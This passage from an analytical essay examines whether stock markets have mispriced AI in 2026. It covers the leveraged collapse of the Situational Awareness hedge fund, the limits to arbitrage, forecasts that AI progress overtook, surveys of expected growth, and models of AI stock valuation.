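In July, investors began to worry about the cost of AI data centers, and many of the fund's stocks fell by about 30%. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), drawing on the *Journal*'s reporting, reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital behind these bets. Rival traders worked out what it owned and shorted those stocks, expecting it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold stock to provide it, and the selling pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner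 compared the episode to a bank run.

On 24 July, less than a week before the end, he told investors that the fall was a good time to add money, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts that an informed manager will want more money at such a moment. His lenders wanted the opposite. Some banks had earlier offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Barclays had turned it away because so much of its money was in one sector.

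Before the market opened on 30 July 2026, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of Situational Awareness's listed stocks at more than 10% below their market value. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that Citadel took only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Situational Awareness repaid its lenders and kept its private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth around $5 billion.

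The fund lost 67% in July, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News' *Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses*. An investor letter that the *Journal* reviewed gives a loss of 65% for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September, both after fees, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Together these two figures imply how well the fund had done by the end of June. If $100 invested in January had become $188.50 after a 65% loss, it must have been worth

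$188.50 / 0.35 = $539

before the loss. That is a gain of 439%, the same figure that the *Financial Times* had reported.

The reported sizes of the fund are hard to reconcile. NDTV reported that its assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion in July, but a fund that lost 67% and had $10 billion left would have started with about $30 billion. Other reports say only that it managed more than $20 billion. Some of these figures may include borrowed money, and others may be out of date.

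The fund as a whole can't have had four times leverage when the fall began, because a 30% fall would have wiped it out. A 67% loss suggests its total exposure was closer to twice its capital. That makes sense if it had borrowed heavily against some of its listed stocks but little against its Anthropic stake.

### Did forced selling make prices wrong?

The fund's stocks rose on the Thursday that news of the sale broke. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes the rally to a forced seller leaving the market. Citadel's main fund, which had been roughly flat for July, ended the month up 5.9%, its best month since 2022, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Since little else about AI changed that week, forced selling had probably pushed these prices too low.

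But the error doesn't seem to have lasted long. Shleifer and Vishny thought that outside investors would rarely rescue a market in this condition, because they would lack the necessary expertise. Citadel, which managed about $71 billion, contacted the fund on Wednesday morning and owned the stocks by Thursday morning. It only had to recognize that a seller in trouble was accepting a low price, which didn't require an opinion about AI in 2040.

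It is also unclear whether July's lows were below the stocks' long-run value, because AI stocks fell heavily again in October and November. The fund's borrowing may have helped push prices too high before July. The fund had bought with borrowed money for two years, and other investors studied its regulatory filings to buy the same stocks. Leverage can lead informed investors to push prices too high as well as too low.

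The more lasting effect was that the fund could bet less. It had about $10 billion left, and Aschenbrenner promised to run its listed stocks without leverage. By November he was already discussing borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, but JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending and the plans weren't final. So for several months, one of the best-known AI investors had much less influence on prices, whether or not he was right about AI.

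### What the record proves

The fund gained 88.5% over nine months that included a 67% loss. Based on the reported figures, $100 invested when the fund opened would have been worth roughly $560 at the end of September. These returns suggest, but don't prove, that Aschenbrenner knew something the market didn't.

The gain depended heavily on borrowing. If the fund had kept its exposure at four times its capital, its holdings would have needed to rise only about 50% to produce a 439% return, compared with about 130% at twice its capital. Measuring skill would require comparing the fund with someone who bought a broad selection of AI infrastructure stocks using the same amount of borrowed money, but the published figures aren't enough to do this.

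Choosing the sector was a good call, since the expansion that Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 did happen. But it was essentially one call, and the fund's positions weren't separate tests of it because they depended on the same view of AI. If the software shorts had been a separate idea, they should have protected the fund when its AI stocks fell by around 30% in late July. Instead, the software stocks rose by a similar amount, so the fund lost on both.

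Two years is also a short record. An excellent manager, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, would have an expected t-statistic of only 1.4 after two years, because the expected t-statistic is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. She would need four years to reach the usual threshold of 2, and a manager with a ratio of 0.5 would need sixteen.

Selection further weakens the evidence. If 1,000 people with no skill each bet a fund on a bold view of technology, and 1% of them make five times their money, ten will appear skilled. Newspapers will write about those ten and ignore most of the rest. Aschenbrenner has a partial defense, because he published his forecast before he made any money from it. But many people published forecasts about AI in 2024, and few readers now look up the forecasts of those who lost money.

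Percentage returns also don't show how much money clients made. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 three months later. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that Jane Street, a trading firm that lost about that much in July on this and other bets, said its stake in the fund was flat for the year. The fund was up about 80% at that point, so Jane Street had presumably added money during the year, after some of the gains. If many clients did the same, they may have made little or lost money as a group.

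The investor Cliff Asness told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". According to the earlier table, four times leverage is well above what the Kelly rule recommends unless AI stocks can be expected to beat cash by about 64% a year. Aschenbrenner's record is decent evidence that he understood where AI spending would go, but it does little to show that he could have corrected how markets priced it. An investor who acted on the same views without borrowing would have survived July easily, but would also have bought far fewer shares.

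### Shares that informed people couldn't trade

For most of the AI boom, Anthropic and OpenAI were private and sold shares in negotiated rounds to investors they chose, so someone who thought either company was undervalued couldn't buy its shares on an exchange. Situational Awareness and Jane Street had stakes in Anthropic, but most investors had to use substitutes, such as shares in chipmakers, cloud companies or the labs' listed shareholders. These substitutes are imperfect because a lab can succeed at the expense of its suppliers or owners. Pessimists had even fewer options, since they could hardly short a company whose shares nobody would lend them.

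Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The stock closed 17% higher that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It fell 8.5% the next day, during the wider crash. It went below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, at around $120, according to *Fortune*.

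These swings are better evidence that investors disagreed than that they had no idea what they were doing. In the formula P = D/(r − g), reducing the gap between the discount rate and growth from 3 percentage points to 2.1 raises the price by about 45%. Two careful investors could easily differ by that much about Anthropic's growth. Only about a twentieth of the company's shares were on sale, so a small group of buyers set the price of the whole company. If more optimistic investors replace more pessimistic ones in that group, the price can rise a lot without anyone making an identifiable mistake. The swings alone can't show whether $83 or $120 was closer to the shares' true value.

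Lab employees probably know the most about the next generation of models, but they are among the least free to trade. US law generally forbids them from trading on important information that their employer hasn't published, such as the results of an unreleased model. They can still trade on their general understanding of AI, but many already have much of their wealth in their employer's shares. A cautious person in that position would sell AI stocks to diversify, even if she thought they were underpriced.

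**Short sellers** can lose more than they can gain. Someone who shorts a $100 share can gain at most $100, and her position grows as the price moves against her. If the share doubles, she has lost $100 and owes a share worth $200. A buyer's position shrinks as it loses money, and the loss can't exceed the $100 paid. The short seller also has to pay a fee to borrow the share. At 5% a year on the original price, ten years of fees would use up half of her greatest possible profit.

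Trading on a long-run view about which companies AI will destroy is especially expensive. An investor might correctly believe that AI will bankrupt a software company in 2036, but if she shorts the stock and it doubles in 2028, she will probably be ruined first. Shleifer and Vishny thought that volatile, fashionable stocks could stay overpriced for this reason. On the most extreme views of AI, the bet might not be worth making, because the money could arrive too late to be of any use.

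### Single companies and the whole market

The economist Paul Samuelson thought the stock market was "micro efficient" but "macro inefficient", meaning that investors are much better at pricing individual companies against one another than at pricing the market as a whole. Jung and Shiller (2005), in *Samuelson's Dictum and the Stock Market*, reviewed research that supports this view and added a simple test using US data since 1926. If investors forecast well, companies whose shares are expensive relative to their dividends should later raise those dividends faster. They found that this relationship was much stronger for individual companies than for the market as a whole.

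The evidence about the whole market is thinner than it may seem, because the period contains only about eight separate decades. Some of the difference between the whole market and individual companies could arise because there is much more data on companies.

Limits to arbitrage help explain why Samuelson might be right. A trader who thinks Nvidia is too cheap relative to AMD can buy Nvidia and short AMD. If AI stocks crash, the short gains roughly what the purchase loses, so her clients and lenders have less reason to panic. A trader who thinks the entire stock market is too expensive has nothing similar to buy as protection. She may also have to wait ten years for prices to fall, and her clients will probably leave before then.

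Applied to AI, Samuelson's view suggests that the relative prices of AI stocks are more reliable than their general level. After the release of Kimi K3, for example, investors sold Zhipu but sold little of Tencent. Traders can check many such relative judgments within months, and can bet on them without also betting on the economy of 2045. They have far fewer ways to correct the price of AI stocks as a group, because the value of nearly all of them depends on how much AI will eventually do.

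The line between the two kinds of judgment isn't always clear. Aschenbrenner's bet on AI suppliers against software companies looked like a comparison between companies, but both sides depended on the same forecast about AI. The software sell-off earlier in 2026 shows that investors can be very unsure about an entire industry, even when they can rank the companies within it. For AI, the market's ranking of two chipmakers is probably more reliable than its ranking of chipmakers against software companies, and its estimate of what AI will add to profits across the economy is probably the least reliable.

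## Whether markets have underrated or overrated AI

An unreliable estimate can be too low or too high. People who say investors underrate AI cite progress that has outpaced forecasts, while people who see a bubble cite share prices and debt.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, published an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Nineteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

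| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was above most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
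| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Forecast errors are smaller on questions closer to what shareholders care about. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The revenue forecast was much closer, and forecasters were right about GDP. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

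Todd's timing also favors finding that people were too pessimistic. In October 2026, Todd could already show that a December forecast was too low if AI had passed it, but could not yet show that one was too high. The five misses also probably share a cause, which makes them look more like one mistake than five separate ones. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters weren't sure the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

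A forecast that proved too low may not have been a mistake. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 expected revenue of $120 billion if the faster pace lasted and $60 billion if it didn't, and thought the two equally likely. Her average forecast would be $90 billion. When the faster pace lasted, she would look far too pessimistic, though her odds might have been sensible. An investor who used the same odds would have paid a fair price for AI stocks and then made a lot of money.

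### The forecasts investors actually use

Stock analysts' forecasts are more closely tied to share prices than superforecasters' predictions about AI mathematics tests, because investors use analysts' forecasts to value companies. According to Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence*, analysts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 expected large technology companies to increase their capital spending by about 20% that year. It rose by more than 50% both times, leaving it at least a quarter higher than they had expected.

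This is the best evidence here that investors underrated AI, at least in the prices of companies that supply data centers. It covers only two years of one boom. It is also weaker evidence about the companies doing the spending, because Nvidia earns revenue when a data center is built, while Microsoft pays for it and its shareholders gain only if customers later pay enough to use it.

### Do the public and the experts disagree about growth?

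Roytburg interpreted the Astra episode as a sign that prices reflect the general public's views. If so, it matters how much those views differ from the views of people who know more about AI. The survey that Halperin helped to run, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast US economic growth. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. The table gives the median forecasts, in percent a year.

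| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

"Rapid" means that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, and the public 18%.

The half percentage point that Halperin mentioned to Roytburg seems to be the gap between the 2.5% in this table and the roughly 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project. It isn't a direct estimate of what AI will add. Growth had already averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so most respondents were forecasting that it would continue at about the same rate.

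The public's and AI experts' growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 percentage points, even for the 2040s. By Halperin's rule of thumb, replacing every ordinary saver with an AI expert would raise real interest rates by about 0.2 points, too little to detect. This weakens the view that prices are wrong because too few investors understand AI. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because of differing views on how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because of differing views on how soon it would arrive. So an investor could know exactly what AI models will be able to do in 2030 and still not know what to pay for stocks.

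However, medians don't show the extreme outcomes, which matter for prices. The typical AI expert sees a one-in-ten chance that, if AI progress is rapid, growth in the late 2040s will exceed 9.3% a year. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, and they may not be typical. The survey closed in February 2026, before AI's big results in mathematics that autumn.

### How much growth do stock prices need?

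In May 2026, the companies in the S&P 500 cost about 94 times their yearly dividends, so $100 of stock paid $1.06 a year. Under the formula P = D/(r − g), the discount rate r then exceeds dividend growth g by only 1.06 percentage points. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts with a 30-year real interest rate of 2.7%, adds 5 percentage points for the risk of holding stocks, and rounds the total to 8%. On those numbers, investors expect dividends to grow forever at about 7% a year after inflation.

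The survey respondents expect the economy to grow by 2.5%. Dividends can't outgrow the economy by that much forever, so either investors are far too optimistic about AI or something is wrong with the calculation.

The dividend growth needed to justify stock prices is quite sensitive to the assumptions used. If investors require only 3% extra return for taking risk, dividends per share need to grow by about 4.6% a year. Companies also buy back their own shares, which spreads the same total dividend over fewer shares. If buybacks retire 1.5% of shares each year, total dividends need to grow by only about 3.1% a year, close to the growth AI experts expect for the whole economy in the 2040s. Stocks can therefore look either wildly overpriced or roughly fairly priced under assumptions that economists defend.

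### Warnings and borrowed money

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) that the Bank also thought share prices still looked too high on some measures after recent falls, and that they depended heavily on AI companies earning the profits investors expect. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and their debts and other commitments came to more than $4 trillion.

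A central bank's job is to worry about what happens if things go wrong, even when assets are correctly priced. The chip company in the first section was correctly priced at $140 and still had a 40% chance of falling to $50. If banks had lent heavily against its shares, a regulator should have worried even though no investor had made a mistake.

But circular financing could make prices too high. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports an extra $7 billion of profit. Investors who value the chipmaker at 20 times its yearly profit would add $140 billion to its value. That is reasonable if revenue from the lab's own customers will pay for the same number of chips every year afterward. If the sale happens only once, investors have treated a one-time profit as a recurring one,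 the same error as multiplying Microsoft's capped income from OpenAI by ten.

### What's in a name?

During the dot-com boom, some investors paid more for companies largely because of their names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain didn't depend on how much business a company did on the internet, and the shares didn't drift back down soon afterward. In later work with other colleagues, Cooper and Rau found that after the crash, companies gained by removing ".com" from their names.

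No rational forecast of profits explains both results. If companies that add "AI" to their names get the same boost, some buyers of AI stocks aren't thinking about profits either. But the dot-com companies were mostly small, and few professional investors followed them or could easily bet against them, whereas thousands of professionals study Nvidia. A silly price for a tiny renamed company is decent evidence that some investors are careless, but it doesn't show that they set the prices of the largest companies.

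### What the spending plans imply

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts in mid-2026 put their spending for that year at $755 billion, about 2.4% of US GDP. None of the companies had issued a formal forecast for 2027, but Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion. They asked how productive AI would have to be for this spending to make sense.

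Their calculation assumes that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. Now suppose they want X times as much. From 2024 to 2027 they must replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, buy the additional equipment, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

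620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 0.75X) = $2,452 billion,

where $2,452 billion is their total spending over the four years. This gives X = 2.7. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment only if AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

AI was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this adds just 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI has a 50% chance of another equally large jump in 2029, and again in 2030:

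| Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The 5% comes from the spending data, but the 20% and 58% depend on the coin flips, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Even the 5% depends on the managers knowing what they are doing. Wachter and Wachter point out that the managers could be caught up in a bubble, as telecom companies were when they laid too much fiber in the late 1990s. Each company might also be building for a market that it expects to win, though they can't all win it. The spending is therefore weak evidence that high stock prices are justified, because the same optimism could explain both.

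In the last column of the table, yearly investment falls to $441 billion if AI makes no further jump, about 60% below the estimate for 2027. This happens even though the first jump was real and the spending on it paid off, because companies will have built the equipment they wanted and will only need to replace it as it wears out. With one more jump, investment stays roughly at its 2027 level. A price for Nvidia that assumes many more years of rapid growth is therefore justified only if AI quickly becomes even more useful than today's spending implies.

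### Fair prices that look like a bubble

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) how the shares of innovative companies can soar and crash even when investors are rational. While a new technology is small, investors can hold a little of it alongside many other stocks, so its failure wouldn't hurt them much. Uncertainty about the technology can then raise the price of its shares. The $100 stock from earlier had a next payout of $3, a discount rate of 7% and certain growth of 4%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 3% or 5%, the stock is worth $75 at 3% and $150 at 5%, or $112.50 on average.

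If the technology does well, the rest of the economy adopts it. Investors can then no longer diversify away its risk, because their jobs and their other stocks depend on it too, so they demand a higher return. At a discount rate of 8%, the two values are $60 and $100, and the price falls to $80. Shareholders lose 29% even though the technology is succeeding and nobody has changed their growth forecast.

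The rise and fall of stock prices around a new technology looks like a bubble in hindsight because people study the technologies that spread, such as railroads and the internet, and those are the ones whose early news was surprisingly good. Investors at the time couldn't know whether a technology would spread through the economy or fail, so they couldn't have predicted the crash and profited from it. A crash in AI stocks in 2027 would therefore not prove that their 2026 prices were too high.

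This explanation can fit almost any rise and fall in stock prices after the fact, yet it can't explain why shares rose so much when companies changed their names. It does predict that AI stocks will move more closely with the rest of the market as AI spreads, which researchers can check.

Chen offers another reason that AI stocks could be expensive without being mispriced. In Chen's model, an AI breakthrough leaves the typical household 25% poorer, so the household buys AI stocks as insurance. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after such a loss.

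How much extra investors pay for this insurance depends on how likely a breakthrough is. At a 1% chance a year, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks, but at 0.5% they cost 1.4 times as much, and at 0.2% about 1.1 times. A risk of extinction reduces the premium, because investors can't benefit from a payout if they don't survive. The premium would mostly disappear if households could buy shares in the private AI companies that gain from the breakthrough, so stock market listings like Anthropic's should shrink it.

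In Wachter and Wachter's model, by contrast, a breakthrough makes the typical investor richer, so AI stocks pay off when investors need money least. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding them, which lowers their price relative to expected profits. Two economists could agree on how much AI companies will earn and still disagree about whether their shares are overpriced, because one expects the gains to reach ordinary investors and the other doesn't.

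There is little evidence to settle this. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but admits that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. Stocks held as insurance against a disaster should lose money on average until the disaster happens. AI stocks have instead made large gains, which fits better with good news about profits, or with growing enthusiasm, than with a steady demand for insurance.

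### Both charges at once

Investors could be too optimistic about AI companies even if they are too pessimistic about AI itself. Suppose they correctly expect AI to be important but think its suppliers will keep most of the profits, when competition will actually pass much of the gain to the companies that use it. The numbers below are invented and are in trillions of dollars.

| | Value without AI | Correct value | Market price |
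| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI suppliers | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| All other companies | 40 | 52 | 44 |
| Total | 50 | 67 | 64 |

AI suppliers are a third too expensive here, other companies are 15% too cheap, and the market as a whole is about 4% too cheap. Looking only at chip stocks would therefore suggest a bubble, even though the value of the whole market would suggest that investors still underrated AI.

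Nobody has shown that actual prices look like this. The reaction to ChatGPT suggests that investors think about which ordinary companies will benefit, and the software sell-off of early 2026 suggests that they can be too pessimistic about companies that AI might hurt. But investors may still overpay for suppliers, because suppliers' gains from AI are easier to see. Nvidia reports AI revenue every quarter, whereas a hospital chain that will save money with AI in 2032 has nothing to report yet.

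Bond and stock prices could also be wrong in opposite directions. If dividends and household spending both grew by 7% a year, the simple interest rate equation with γ = 1 would put the real rate near 8%, but the actual 30-year rate was 2.7%. Taken literally, these figures imply that stock investors expect a boom that bond investors don't, so either stocks or bonds are too expensive.

But steady bond yields and high stock prices could both be right. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth comes in rare jumps, with about a 4% chance of one each year after 2030. In a year without a jump, a safe dollar is as useful as ever. Even if AI comes to dominate the economy, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand on stocks rises by about three points. Yields and stock prices could also both be right if the gains go to a small group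 of owners, since most savers would then have no reason to save less.

Todd's scores mostly concern what people expected in 2025, while the Bank of England was worried about prices in November 2026. Investors who were too pessimistic in 2025 may have overcorrected after watching AI beat every forecast.
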